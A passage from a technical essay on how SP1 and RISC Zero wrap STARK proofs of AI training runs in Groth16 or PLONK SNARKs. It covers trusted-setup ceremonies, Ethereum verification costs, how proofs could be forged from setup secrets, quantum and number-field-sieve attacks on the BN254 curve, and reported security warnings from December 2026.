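(βuᵢ(x) + αvᵢ(x) + wᵢ(x))G

for each variable of a particular circuit. The second phase chooses δ and divides the points for the witness by it. (In Groth's original scheme, the setup also divides the points for the public inputs by a secret γ.)

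The first phase cannot safely do this division in advance. If it published every αxⁱG and βxⁱG divided by δ, a prover could assemble a C that contained αvᵢ for one variable and βuᵢ for another, and the equation would no longer force consistent values. The points divided by δ must therefore exist only in the combinations that the circuit prescribes. Changing the circuit changes those combinations, so it requires a new second phase. Succinct can avoid repeating the second phase between releases by leaving the circuits unchanged, as it did from version 6.1.0 to 6.10.0.

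No single person should know the secrets, so developers split the job among many participants. Take x as an example:

1. The first participant picks a random x₁ and publishes x₁G, x₁²G, x₁³G and so on.
2. The second picks x₂ and multiplies the first point by x₂, the next by x₂² and the next by x₂³. The list now contains the powers of x₁x₂.
3. Every later participant does the same, and the final secret is the product of all their numbers.

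Recovering x without solving a discrete logarithm requires every factor, so if even one participant deletes theirs, the others cannot reconstruct x, even by working together. The second phase works similarly for δ. Each participant multiplies δH by a random number and divides the witness points by the same number.

Anyone can check the published points with pairings. If the list contains successive powers of x, then e(x²G, H) equals e(xG, xH), and the same kind of test works for every later pair. In the second phase, pairing a witness point with δH must give the same result before and after each contribution. Participants also prove that they know their own factors and applied them to the previous list. Otherwise, the last participant could discard all earlier contributions and publish a list made only from their own secret number. These tests show that the points are well formed, but no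 test can show that a participant deleted their secret.

Succinct names 18 contributors to its Groth16 ceremony. Six work for Succinct and the other twelve for seven outside organisations, including Coinbase, Polygon and Offchain Labs. This improves on an earlier SP1 ceremony, which had seven contributors and no public call for participants, according to L2BEAT's *SP1*. A forger would need every contributor's secret, so a reader who trusts just one contributor has enough reason to trust the setup. The contributors' independence therefore matters more than their number.

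### PLONK with KZG commitments

SP1 offers a second wrapper, based on PLONK, for users who don't accept its Groth16 ceremony. Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru introduced PLONK in 2019, and SP1 uses it with KZG polynomial commitments. A polynomial commitment is a short value that fixes a polynomial and lets the prover later prove its values at chosen points. STARKs use Merkle trees and FRI for this.

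A KZG commitment to a polynomial f is the single point f(x)G, where x is again a secret from the setup. To prove that f(z) = y, the prover uses the fact that f(X) − y is divisible by X − z exactly when the claim is true. The polynomial u from the earlier example has the value 38 at 4, and

5X² − 13X + 10 − 38 = (X − 4)(5X + 7).

The prover sends the point (5x + 7)G, and the verifier checks that

e(u(x)G − 38G, H) = e((5x + 7)G, xH − 4H).

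For a false value such as 39, no quotient polynomial exists, so the prover cannot calculate a suitable point from the published powers of x.

PLONK writes the circuit as a list of gates, each with a left input, a right input and an output. The prover commits to polynomials that hold these values. Other polynomials describe what each gate does and which gates share a value. To show that the shared values agree, the prover calculates two long products over all the values, using random numbers drawn after the commitments. Except with negligible probability, the products match only if the values agree wherever the circuit connects them. The random numbers come from a hash, as in a STARK, so PLONK depends on the Fiat–Shamir heuristic as well as on the curve.

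In PLONK, anyone can commit to the polynomials that describe a new circuit using only the published powers of x, and anyone else can check the commitments by repeating the calculation. The setup is therefore universal, so one ceremony serves every circuit up to a certain size. PLONK's proofs are longer because each one has to prove the connections between gates, which Groth16 builds into points that only the holders of δ could produce.

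SP1 takes its powers of x from Aztec Ignition, a ceremony that the company Aztec ran in 2019. It was open to the public and had 176 participants, according to L2BEAT. Succinct's page on proof types says that PLONK "does not require a trusted setup", but this is true only in that SP1 needs no new one. If all 176 participants had kept their numbers and pooled them, they could forge PLONK proofs too.

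KZG's security also rests on a slightly stronger assumption than the hardness of the ordinary discrete logarithm problem, in which an attacker sees only a single pair of points, G and xG. In *Mira*, Beal and Fisch state this assumption as nobody being able to feasibly find x even when given xG, x²G, x³G and so on, in both groups.

Succinct estimates that a PLONK proof takes three to four times as long to generate as a Groth16 proof. Groth16 took 26 seconds in the laptop timings in the previous section, so PLONK would add about a minute, which is negligible next to ten hours of STARK proving. Succinct recommends PLONK to anyone uneasy about the Groth16 ceremony. PLONK is a strong choice for a proof about a long training run unless the proof has to be as small as possible. Both wrappers use BN254, so choosing PLONK doesn't reduce the dependence on that curve.

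### What each proof costs on Ethereum

Ethereum has built-in operations for arithmetic on BN254. The Ethereum Improvement Proposals entry for the pairing operation explains that developers chose this curve because it suited zero-knowledge proofs and allowed them to reuse components from the cryptocurrency Zcash. The operation takes a list of pairs of points and reports only whether the product of their pairings equals 1. A Groth16 verifier therefore moves everything to one side and tests whether

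e(−A, B) · e(αG, βH) · e(L, γH) · e(C, δH) = 1.

This makes four pairings, one more than in Groth's count. The value e(αG, βH) never changes, so a verifier on an ordinary computer can calculate it once and store it. But *Groth16 Soundness Proof* points out that Ethereum's operation cannot accept a stored pairing value. The paper considers folding the constant into L, but that would mean publishing an extra point, which an attacker could also use.

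*EIP-1108* (Salazar Cardozo and Williamson, 2018) sets the cost of a pairing check at 45,000 gas plus 34,000 for each pairing. A point multiplication costs 6,000 gas and an addition costs 150. The gas cost of verifying a proof with five public inputs is as follows.

| Item | Gas |
|---|---|
| Four pairings: 45,000 + 4 × 34,000 | 181,000 |
| Five public inputs: 5 × (6,000 + 150) | 30,750 |
| Basic charge for a transaction | 21,000 |
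| Proof data: 356 bytes at up to 16 gas | up to 5,696 |
| Total | about 238,000 |

Succinct's own figure is about 270,000 gas. If that includes the basic charge, roughly 30,000 gas remains for the contract's other work, such as receiving and hashing the program's output.

The table lists 356 bytes, but Succinct's documentation lists 260, which matches the 256 bytes of the three points plus a four-byte label for the verification key. The version 6 code requires another 96 bytes between the label and the points, for the exit code, the root of the recursion list and the nonce. An older release, *sp1-recursion-gnark-ffi 3.0.0*, had only two public inputs, so the 260-byte figure probably dates from that format. If the gas figure is equally old, the three new inputs add about 18,000 gas to it. Neither the extra bytes nor the extra gas would change the comparison with a STARK.

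Succinct says a PLONK proof is about 868 bytes and takes about 300,000 gas to verify. That is more than three times the size of the documented Groth16 proof, but verification takes only about a tenth more gas. PLONK's verifier can combine all its KZG checks into one equation with two pairings, which use 113,000 gas. Most of the remaining gas goes to point multiplications, because the verifier has to combine many commitments.

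The minimum of about 8 million gas for posting a 200-kilobyte STARK comes from a formula by Wahrstätter and Buterin (2024), in *EIP-7623*. A zero byte counts as one token and any other byte as four, and a transaction costs

21,000 + max(4 × tokens + execution, 10 × tokens),

where "execution" is the gas for the contract's computation. Almost every byte of a STARK is non-zero, so 200,000 bytes make about 800,000 tokens, and the second term sets the price. The first term starts at 3.2 million, so the contract could spend up to 4.8 million gas on checking the STARK before the total rose any further.

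Ethereum's developers set these prices and have changed them before. Before EIP-1108 lowered them, four pairings cost 420,000 gas. Salazar Cardozo and Williamson proposed the cut after faster software reduced the running time to about 1.7 milliseconds plus 1.3 milliseconds per pairing. Four pairings would take about 7 milliseconds at that speed, close to the 5 milliseconds that the laptop in the previous section needed for a whole Groth16 verification.

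The next planned change would widen the gap. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025), a draft for Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade, would raise the minimum price of data to 64 gas per byte and leave the price of pairings unchanged. Posting the 200,000-byte STARK would then cost at least 12.8 million gas, about 47 times Succinct's figure for Groth16. The cost of the Groth16 transaction would hardly change, because its computation costs far more than its few hundred bytes, so the minimum doesn't apply. In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation (2026) had the new prices running on developers' test networks. Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim*, reported that Ethereum's developers then postponed a larger public test in October without setting a date for the main network.

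## Why a wrapped proof is only as strong as its outer layer

The verifier of a wrapped proof checks only the outer SNARK and never sees the STARK. For SP1, the verifier receives three curve points and five public inputs, and tests one equation. An honest prover needs a valid STARK to find points that satisfy the equation, but a forger who can find them some other way needs no STARK, execution trace or training run.

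The public inputs don't stop someone who can forge the outer proof. The program's key and the root of the recursion list are public, and the forger can set the exit code to zero, choose any nonce, and put any model fingerprint and any compute limit in the output.

A forger has to break only the outer proof, because the verifier doesn't check the inner one. *The Definitive CSP*, a research document about making proofs on phones, applies the same reasoning to ProveKit, whose main proof is hash-based. It gives the reliance on BN254 and on wrapping as reasons ProveKit is unsuitable for post-quantum verification on a blockchain.

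### A bound on the chance of forgery

Take a forger with a fixed amount of computing power. Let ε_out be the chance of producing an accepted outer proof without having an accepted STARK, and let ε_in be the chance of producing an accepted STARK for a false claim. Then

P(forgery) ≤ ε_out + ε_in.

If the Groth16 circuit encodes the STARK verifier correctly, a forger who produces an accepted outer proof of a false claim must have broken one of the two layers. We can find out which by running the extractor that knowledge soundness provides. If the extractor fails to find a STARK proof that the verifier accepts, the forger has broken the outer layer. If it finds one, that STARK proof supports a false claim, so the forger and the extractor together have broken the inner layer.

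As with recursion, plain soundness would not be enough here. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving the outputs of commercial language models, calls it "vacuous" for hash commitments.

The extractor also takes time, so ε_in must hold against a somewhat more powerful forger. Some extractors rerun the prover several times, and recursion multiplies these reruns at every level. The extractor in *FlashProve-Next* avoids reruns by reading the prover's hash queries from a table, and it fails with probability below 2^−86. Bounds of this form are older than wrappers. *Polynomially Low Error PCPs with polyloglog n Queries via Modular Composition* (2015) separately bounds the errors of an inner and an outer verifier for a theoretical relative of STARKs.

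The sum is close to the true value. A forger can break the outer layer and publish the result directly, or break the inner layer and put the false STARK through the ordinary wrapper. The best forger's chance of success is therefore between one and two times that of the better attack. Wrapping cannot make a proof sounder than its STARK, and when the two layers are equally strong, it reduces security by at most one bit.

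Suppose the STARK has 120 bits of security and the outer layer has 80. In the simplest model, each step of an attack is an independent guess, so an attack of 2^60 steps succeeds with probability 2^−60 against the STARK and 2^−20 against the outer layer. The table lists the sum of these two probabilities for several combinations.

| STARK | Outer layer | Bound for a forger with 2^60 steps |
|---|---|---|
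| 120 bits | 80 bits | 2^−20, about one in a million |
| 200 bits | 80 bits | 2^−20, about one in a million |
| 120 bits | 90 bits | 2^−30, about one in a billion |
| 100 bits | 100 bits | 2^−39, about one in 550 billion |
| 120 bits | 50 bits | no protection |

Raising the STARK's security from 120 to 200 bits would require opening about 27 more positions, at three bits each, without making the wrapped proof any safer. Adding ten bits to the outer layer would make forgery a thousand times less likely. Real attacks on a curve don't consist of independent guesses, and most yield little until they are nearly complete, but the two chances of forgery still add, whatever their values.

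Recursion complicates the inner term, which then has to cover many STARKs. In RISC Zero, a run of a million segments involves about three million STARKs, counting the segments, lifts and joins. If each had an error of 2^−60 against a forger with 2^60 steps, the errors would add up to about 2^−38. This overstates the risk, because the forger has to divide those steps among all the STARKs. But even with an inner error of 2^−38, an outer layer with 80 bits would be much weaker than the inner one.

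### Forging a proof with the setup secrets

Groth's own paper contains a method for forging proofs. To show that a proof reveals nothing about the witness, cryptographers construct a simulator, an algorithm that produces equally convincing proofs without the witness. The simulator must have something an ordinary prover lacks, or anyone could forge proofs. In Groth16, it is given the setup secrets α, β, γ, δ and x.

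Groth's simulator picks two random numbers r and s and sets A = rG and B = sH. Let ℓ and c be the numbers hidden in L and C. The verification equation then becomes

rs = αβ + γℓ + δc.

The public inputs and the secrets determine γℓ, so the only unknown is c, and the simulator calculates

c = (rs − αβ − γℓ)/δ.

The formula doesn't contain the witness, and it works even when the claim is false. An ordinary prover can't use it because the setup publishes points divided by δ only in the combinations that the circuit defines.

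*toxic waste forgery*, a teaching notebook, sets such a forgery as an exercise, using arithmetic modulo 101 and a circuit for knowing the square root of a public number. Suppose the public number is 2. No number has the square 2 modulo 101, so the claim is false. For this circuit, γℓ is simply the public number. With α = 3, β = 5 and δ = 7, a forger who picks r = 10 and s = 4 needs

40 = 15 + 2 + 7c.

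The solution is c = 61, since 7 × 61 = 427, which leaves remainder 23 modulo 101. The verifier would accept the result.

A forger doesn't need all five secrets. When vladyslavmunin asked in *NIZK arguments for QAP GRO16 proof simulation* which ones are enough, another forum member replied that a prover with δ could generate fake proofs. This is correct because the forger can set A = αG and B = βH, which are both public points, so that rs and αβ cancel, leaving γℓ + δc = 0. Anyone can calculate the point γL from the first phase of the ceremony, so the forger only has to divide it by δ and change the sign to get C. In the toy example, c is now 43. A verifier could reject proofs in which A equals αG, but the forger can avoid this check by multiplying A by a random number and dividing B by the same number, which leaves their pairing unchanged.

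The setup's public output includes H and δH, so a forger can find δ by solving one discrete logarithm. The next section covers how hard that is. Once the forger has δ, each forgery takes a few point multiplications on an ordinary computer. Since δ belongs to the wrapper's circuit, the same value works for every program and every user. For SP1, it would also work for every release from 6.1.0 to 6.10.0, because the circuit stayed the same.

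Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) call this an "on-setup" attack in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* and give Tornado Cash as an example. A quantum computer breaks fixed public parameters once, and ordinary computers can then reuse the result. They note that Bitcoin doesn't have this weakness, because a thief has to solve a separate discrete logarithm for each key.

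The cryptocurrency Zcash has a similar weakness. According to a Zcash design proposal cited in *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* (Ivezic, 2026), computing one discrete logarithm on the curve BLS12-381 is enough to attack both Sprout and Sapling, two of Zcash's older privacy pools.

SP1's PLONK wrapper has the same problem with the secret x behind its KZG commitments. The polynomial 5X² − 13X + 10 from the previous section has the value 38 at 4. Suppose a forger wants to claim 39 and has found that x = 5. The polynomial's value at 5 is 70, so the verifier's equation requires a point wG with

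70 − 39 = w·(5 − 4).

The forger sends 31G, and the false value passes. Without x, nobody could divide by x − 4. One discrete logarithm again reveals x, which compromises every circuit that uses the same powers of x. A forger who found the x from Aztec Ignition could attack SP1 and any other project that relies on that ceremony.

### What survives a break

Breaking the curve destroys soundness, but the witness stays secret. Groth defines zero knowledge against an observer who already holds all the setup secrets. Even this observer can't distinguish a real proof from a simulated one, because in both cases A and B are uniformly random points and the verification equation then fixes C. Somebody who breaks BN254 in ten years will therefore learn nothing from a Groth16 proof about the training data behind it. With encryption, by contrast, an attacker can store messages today and read them after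 a break.

The guarantee assumes that the setup ran correctly and that the prover chose fresh random numbers. It also covers only the proof, so an application that encrypts data with elliptic curves could still lose its privacy. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* similarly distinguishes quantum threats to authenticity, which include forged signatures and forged zero-knowledge proofs, from threats to confidentiality.

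After a break, the verifier accepts both honest proofs and forgeries from the simulator, and perfect zero knowledge means that no statistical test can tell them apart.

The inner STARK also remains hard to forge, if the developer kept it. The last STARK in the pipeline hashes modulo BN254's prime p, but it contains no points on the curve, so computing discrete logarithms doesn't help anyone forge it. IPTF's *PQ Threat Landscape* lists STARKs as safe against quantum computers, but the formal evidence is incomplete. Ivezic reports that Block and co-authors proved the relevant security properties for FRI and for a model of the Plonky2 proof system, but only sketched the proof for RISC Zero. Those proofs also don't establish that the deployed software matches the mathematical model.

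A regulator who doubted an old Groth16 proof of a training run could ask the developer for the original STARK and check it on a laptop in milliseconds. With SP1, the STARK might reveal something about the training data, because SP1's STARKs aren't zero-knowledge. If the developer deleted the STARK, nobody can recover it from the wrapped proof, so the developer would have to prove the run again from the original data.

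### New forgeries and old proofs

In a June 2026 analysis that Ivezic describes, the Swiss cryptologist Andreas Renz distinguishes two consequences of a cryptographic break. In forward forgery, someone makes a new false proof, and a verifier that still relies on the old cryptography accepts it. In retroactive trust erosion, existing proofs lose value as evidence because a forger could now produce identical-looking ones.

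Renz calls the threat "collect now, forge later", by analogy with attackers who store encrypted messages to decrypt them later. Ivezic objects that a forger has nothing to collect, since verification keys and contracts are already public. Past proofs don't help a forger either. Forward forgery remains possible only as long as someone runs the old verifier.

Some blockchain applications can replace their verifiers through a governance vote, but others cannot. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, and its four pools held about $444 million worth of ether when the Ethereum Foundation issued its warning about BN254, according to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026). Justin Drake, one of the two researchers behind the warning, said that a single forged proof could drain Tornado Cash, so the Foundation advised users to withdraw. CoinLab found no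 report of an attack.

Adding a safer verifier alongside the old one doesn't help if either can approve a claim, because a forger will use the old one. Renz recommends running both for a transition period, but Ivezic points out that this works only until the old proof system is broken. If a claim is accepted only with valid proofs of it from both systems, a forger has to break both.

How much a break in Groth16 undermines trust in an older proof depends on what else people know about that proof. A Groth16 proof contains no date, so nobody can tell from its 256 bytes alone whether it was made before or after the break. A trusted record that the proof existed before the break restores most of its value. A blockchain can provide such a record as long as the network's consensus remains secure, because forging a new proof doesn't alter old blocks. A regulator's own receipt log might satisfy the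 regulator, but perhaps not a court or a foreign government.

Babbush and colleagues kept their quantum circuits for breaking elliptic curves secret and published an SP1 proof with a Groth16 wrapper to show how small the circuits are. They released a corrected version in April 2026 after others found a software bug. If someone breaks BN254 later, a copy of the corrected proof reliably dated to April 2026 will still be evidence that they had the circuits, but an undated copy will show very little.

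The date helps only if several other things are true:

- The record must fix the proof and its public inputs, or a hash of both. A note that "a proof was received" would allow someone to substitute another proof later.
- The dating method must survive the same break. A quantum computer could also forge a timestamp that depends on an elliptic-curve signature, unless another trusted record already contains it.
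- The proof must be older than the first break, which may be earlier than the first public one. An attacker who finds δ has good reason to keep quiet, so a proof from 2024 is stronger evidence than one from the week before a public warning.

No date protects against a dishonest setup, because its participants could have forged proofs from the first day.

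## What it takes to break the curve, with quantum and with ordinary computers

A forger who wants δ has to solve one discrete logarithm on BN254. The setup publishes δ times a point in each of the two groups, because honest provers need both to randomise their proofs. The forger can therefore work in the first group, where coordinates have only 254 bits. No known quantum computer is close to large enough for this. On ordinary computers, the best published attack takes about 2^100 steps, too many for anyone to carry out. In early December 2026, a series of warnings led some cryptographers to suspect that a much faster attack exists, but nobody has published one.

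### The cost of a quantum attack

To find the hidden period of xU + yW with Shor's algorithm, a quantum computer holds many values of x and y in superposition, evaluates the function for all of them together, then applies the Fourier transform and measures the result. Most of the computation is adding curve points. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent design by Häner and colleagues that makes 28 such additions. Each one handles 16 bits of x or y by looking up one of about 65,000 precomputed points. The part of a point addition that takes the most computation is a division modulo a large prime.

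Engineers measure the resources a quantum attack needs in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit built from many less reliable physical ones. A Toffoli gate flips one bit only if two others are both 1. The attack's arithmetic needs millions of these gates, and they largely determine its running time.

In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, published estimates of what a quantum computer would need to break secp256k1, the 256-bit curve behind Bitcoin's signatures. One version of their attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 and 70 million. Either would run on fewer than half a million physical qubits, down from about 9 million in an earlier estimate. They allow 15 microseconds per gate, 10 for the control electronics to react and 5 as a margin. At that rate, 70 million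 gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23.

The team published only a zero-knowledge proof about its circuits, but the secrecy had little effect because *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) openly described comparable circuits in June. In July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of logical qubits to 835, from the previous record of 1,098 by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher. The last column of the table uses the same 15 microseconds per gate for every design.

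| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,450 | 70 million | 18 minutes |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,200 | 90 million | 23 minutes |
| Chevignard and co-authors | 1,098 | 295 billion | 51 days |
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | 2 billion | 8 hours |
| Guang and colleagues, 102 short runs | 1,246 | 1.2 billion in total | 5 hours |

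Using fewer logical qubits doesn't necessarily make the machine smaller. A single logical error can spoil a run, so the tolerable error rate falls as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates grows. That product is about 15 times as large for the 835-qubit design as for Google's 1,200-qubit version, so each logical qubit must be about 15 times as reliable, which takes more physical qubits.

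Guang and colleagues split the attack into 102 runs of 11.9 million gates. Each run reveals only a little about the secret, and an ordinary computer combines the results. Measured by the same product, the largest run is 3.87 times smaller than in the design by Häner and colleagues, but the total work is almost nine times greater. The method recovered the key in all 563 simulated trials.

Slow quantum hardware would be good enough for forging proofs, because the points of a trusted setup stay public for years. A thief who intercepts a Bitcoin transaction, by contrast, has about ten minutes to find the key. Machines built from neutral atoms or trapped ions are two to three orders of magnitude slower than superconducting ones, according to Babbush and colleagues, so an 18-minute attack would take between 30 hours and 13 days. Such machines might also need fewer qubits. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation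 of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) cites a Caltech estimate that Shor's algorithm could run on as few as 10,000 atoms.

All these figures are for secp256k1 or for 256-bit curves in general, so any figure for BN254 is an extrapolation. The difference in length hardly matters. Luo and colleagues give the number of logical qubits for an n-bit prime as

3n + 6⌊log₂ n⌋ + 19,

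where the brackets mean rounding down. This comes to 835 for 256 bits and 823 for 254. The form of the prime could matter more. The prime of secp256k1 is 2^256 − 2^32 − 977, so close to a power of two that taking remainders is cheap. BN254's prime has no such shortcut, and a circuit that relies on it would need more gates on BN254. This could change the running time somewhat, but not the kind of machine that an attacker needs.

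### What quantum machines can do so far

Google's estimate assumes a flat grid of qubits, each connected to four neighbours, with one error per thousand operations. Babbush and colleagues describe this as a scaled-up version of processors that Google has already demonstrated, but the scaling is the hard part. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 physical qubits, and its best-known experiment stored a single logical qubit. The attack needs nearly 5,000 times as many physical qubits and has to calculate with more than a thousand logical ones.

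Other designs use fewer physical qubits but have stricter hardware requirements. One error-correcting code could bring the total close to 100,000, but every qubit would need seven connections, some of them to distant qubits, and nobody had demonstrated this in a superconducting device when Babbush and colleagues wrote. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that breaking 2048-bit RSA would take 22,593 qubits and about three days, with qubits that suppress one kind of error in hardware.

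Much of the progress has come from better algorithms and better error correction, so it can't be measured only by counting the qubits in today's machines. The estimate of half a million qubits is nearly 20 times lower than the earlier one, without any change in the hardware. Babbush and colleagues also think there may be more room to improve attacks on elliptic curves than attacks on RSA, because researchers have studied RSA far more.

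### How the number field sieve weakened BN254

The simplest attack on an ordinary computer looks for collisions. With W = sU again, the attacker calculates xU + yW for many random pairs (x, y) until two of them give the same point. Then x₁ + s·y₁ = x₂ + s·y₂, modulo the size of the group, and

s = (x₁ − x₂)/(y₂ − y₁).

With n points there are about n²/2 pairs to compare, so in a group of size 2^254 a collision becomes likely after roughly 2^127 steps. Guang and colleagues point out that an algorithm restricted to the group operations learns about the secret only from such collisions. A faster attack has to use something specific to the curve.

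BN254 offers a second route because it has a pairing. Since

e(δG, H) = e(G, H)^δ,

the attacker can move the problem into the third group and look for δ there. The elements of that group belong to a finite field of p^12 elements, so writing one down takes 12 × 254 = 3,048 bits. The field is much larger than the curve, but it allows a technique that doesn't work on curve points, which is to break numbers into small factors.

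For example, suppose an attacker wants the s for which 2^s leaves remainder 55 modulo 101. Exponents repeat every 100, so the attacker can ignore multiples of 100 in them. Since 2^7 = 128 leaves 27, which is 3³, three times the base-2 logarithm of 3 must equal 7. That logarithm is 69, because 3 × 69 = 207, which reduces to 7. Next, 2 × 55 = 110 leaves 9, which is 3². Therefore 1 + s equals 2 × 69 = 138, which reduces to 38, and s is 37. The attacker found s from two numbers with small factors, without searching for s itself.

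The number field sieve applies this idea to very large fields. It collects many relations between small factors, solves them as a system of linear equations, and then expresses the target in terms of the same factors. Most of the computation goes into finding numbers that split completely into small factors. Small numbers do so far more often than large ones, so any trick that makes the numbers smaller speeds up the attack.

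In 2016 Kim and Barbulescu published a version that benefits from two features of BN254. One is the exponent 12. Since 12 is not prime, the attacker can build the field in two stages, first p^i and then (p^i)^j, and do part of the calculation in the smaller field, as *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026), an Internet draft, explains. The other is the form of p. Curves of this family have a prime given by

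p = 36u⁴ + 36u³ + 24u² + 6u + 1,

and for BN254 the seed u has only 63 bits. The formula makes the curve easy to construct, but it also lets the attacker represent the field with polynomials that have small coefficients, which keeps the numbers small.

For a field of Q elements, the sieve's running time is roughly

exp(c · (ln Q)^(1/3) · (ln ln Q)^(2/3)).

For primes of this special form, the 2016 method lowered the constant c from about 1.92 to 1.53, a factor of 1.26. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so it can't give a reliable number of security bits by itself. But cryptographers had rated BN254 at about 128 bits, and dividing 128 by 1.26 gives about 102, which is close to the more detailed estimates.

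Those estimates range from 96 to 103 bits. davidlazar (2017), in *x/crypto/bn256*, reported about 96 bits for a similar curve in the Go programming language's library. The Internet draft puts BN254 at no more than 100 bits, and Zellic's *BN254 security level*, part of an audit report, puts it at around 102. *Praxis* (2026) relays a calculation by Aranha, El Housni and Guillevic of about 2^103 operations. Nobody has run the sieve on a field of this size, so all of these estimates are extrapolations from smaller cases and simulations.

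Even at the lower figures, an attack was impractical, since a machine performing 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years to perform 2^100 steps. Zcash still moved to the curve BLS12-381 because of the lost security margin, according to Zellic. That curve's prime has 381 bits, so the corresponding field has 4,572 bits instead of 3,048, and the sieve needs many more steps.

In the sieve, collecting the relations and solving the equations depend on the field but not on the target, just as the logarithm of 3 in the example would help with any other number modulo 101. After doing this work once, an attacker could find further logarithms on BN254 with much less computation, and so could recover RISC Zero's δ, SP1's δ and the secret x of the Aztec Ignition ceremony.

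### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies named no algorithms and saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic had published results on lattice cryptography two days earlier, but it was unclear whether the agencies meant those results.

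In its guidance, the NSA also told operators to record which algorithms each system uses and to check particularly for those outside its approved lists. Its examples include EdDSA signatures, most elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and pairing-based cryptography. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance doesn't describe any of these as broken.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains Go's cryptography library, drew the stronger conclusion in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The guidance excludes the common 256-bit curves but accepts P-384 and RSA as stopgaps. Pairing-based systems also mostly use groups of about 256 bits, which is consistent with their place on the list. Valsorda expects the attack to run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without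 a machine to run it, and the agencies mentioned no progress on such machines. He thinks "immediate and widespread" could describe an attack that is barely practical and that few organisations can afford.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list "with less confidence". The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect them on the list with or without a new attack. He suspects the NSA is urging haste simply because AI is getting better at mathematics while government equipment takes years to replace. He and Valsorda largely agree on what to do next.

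Hurst is right that the list is weak evidence. It covers algorithms that the NSA had not approved, so pairing-based cryptography would belong on it whether or not BN254 had become weaker. Valsorda's argument that the attack is for ordinary computers is more persuasive because it rests on the joint statement rather than the list, but it still doesn't show which algorithms the discoveries affect.

People who had been briefed, or who had sources, added some hints over the following days. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected them:

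- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed, that the matter was serious and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.
- The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, but he cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said that people were reading too much into the advisories.

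Schneier cautions that cryptographers may call a system broken when an attack needs clearly fewer steps than the designers promised, even if nobody can carry out that many steps. In that sense, the number field sieve broke BN254 in 2016.

On 3 December nine Bitcoin developers said that they knew of no concrete attack and had only public information, so their statement is little evidence of what the AI companies found. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that researchers using unreleased models had found weaknesses in some internet security systems. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, according to Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*.

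The Ethereum Foundation went further on 6 December, warning in a post called "A security warning about the BN254 curve" that people must now consider the curve insecure, even against attackers without a quantum computer. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026), an AI-written summary, lists the affected projects. Besides Tornado Cash, the privacy systems RAILGUN and Privacy Pools use BN254. The Foundation also asked teams behind rollups, bridges and other applications with BN254 proofs, on any blockchain, to review their other defences. This advice covers applications that rely on a RISC Zero or SP1 wrapper. Ordinary wallets and Ethereum's base layer need no action.

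The Foundation advised Tornado Cash users to withdraw calmly over the coming weeks. That advice fits an attack that is expensive or still theoretical better than one anybody could run overnight. It doesn't settle how practical the attack is, because rushing a withdrawal is also dangerous. For example, fake websites could steal users' secret notes.

Outsiders may have to wait for an answer. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wanted to see future findings first, according to Soghoian.

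### What a cost of N/3 bits would mean

The new attack reportedly reduces the work of computing a discrete logarithm on a curve from N/2 bits to N/3, where N is the length of the group's size in bits. Neither the agencies nor the AI companies have confirmed this figure. If it is correct and applies to every curve, the numbers would be as follows.

| Curve | N | N/2 | N/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN254 | 254 | 127 | 85 |
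| BLS12-381 | 255 | 128 | 85 |
| P-256 and secp256k1 | 256 | 128 | 85 |
| P-384 | 384 | 192 | 128 |

The sieve had already reduced BN254's security below 127 bits, so the real drop would be from about 100 bits to 85. A machine that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about a year for the attack instead of 40,000 years.

That machine would be very large. If each step takes as much work as adding two curve points, it needs about six multiplications of 254-bit numbers, each of which takes at least 16 word multiplications. The whole attack would then need about 3 × 10^27 word multiplications. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The two kinds of operation are not equivalent, and AI chips are not designed for this arithmetic. But the large AI developers are among the organisations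 with the most computing power, and the proofs are supposed to check their claims about training runs.

The N/3 figure might not hold equally well for every curve, because any such attack must exploit the coordinates of the points or some other structure of the curve. Collisions alone can't beat N/2. The figure might also leave out preparation. Cryptographers have long known how to find a discrete logarithm in about 2^(N/3) steps, but only after about 2^(2N/3) steps of preparation. For BN254 the preparation would take about 2^169 steps, so this older method is no threat.

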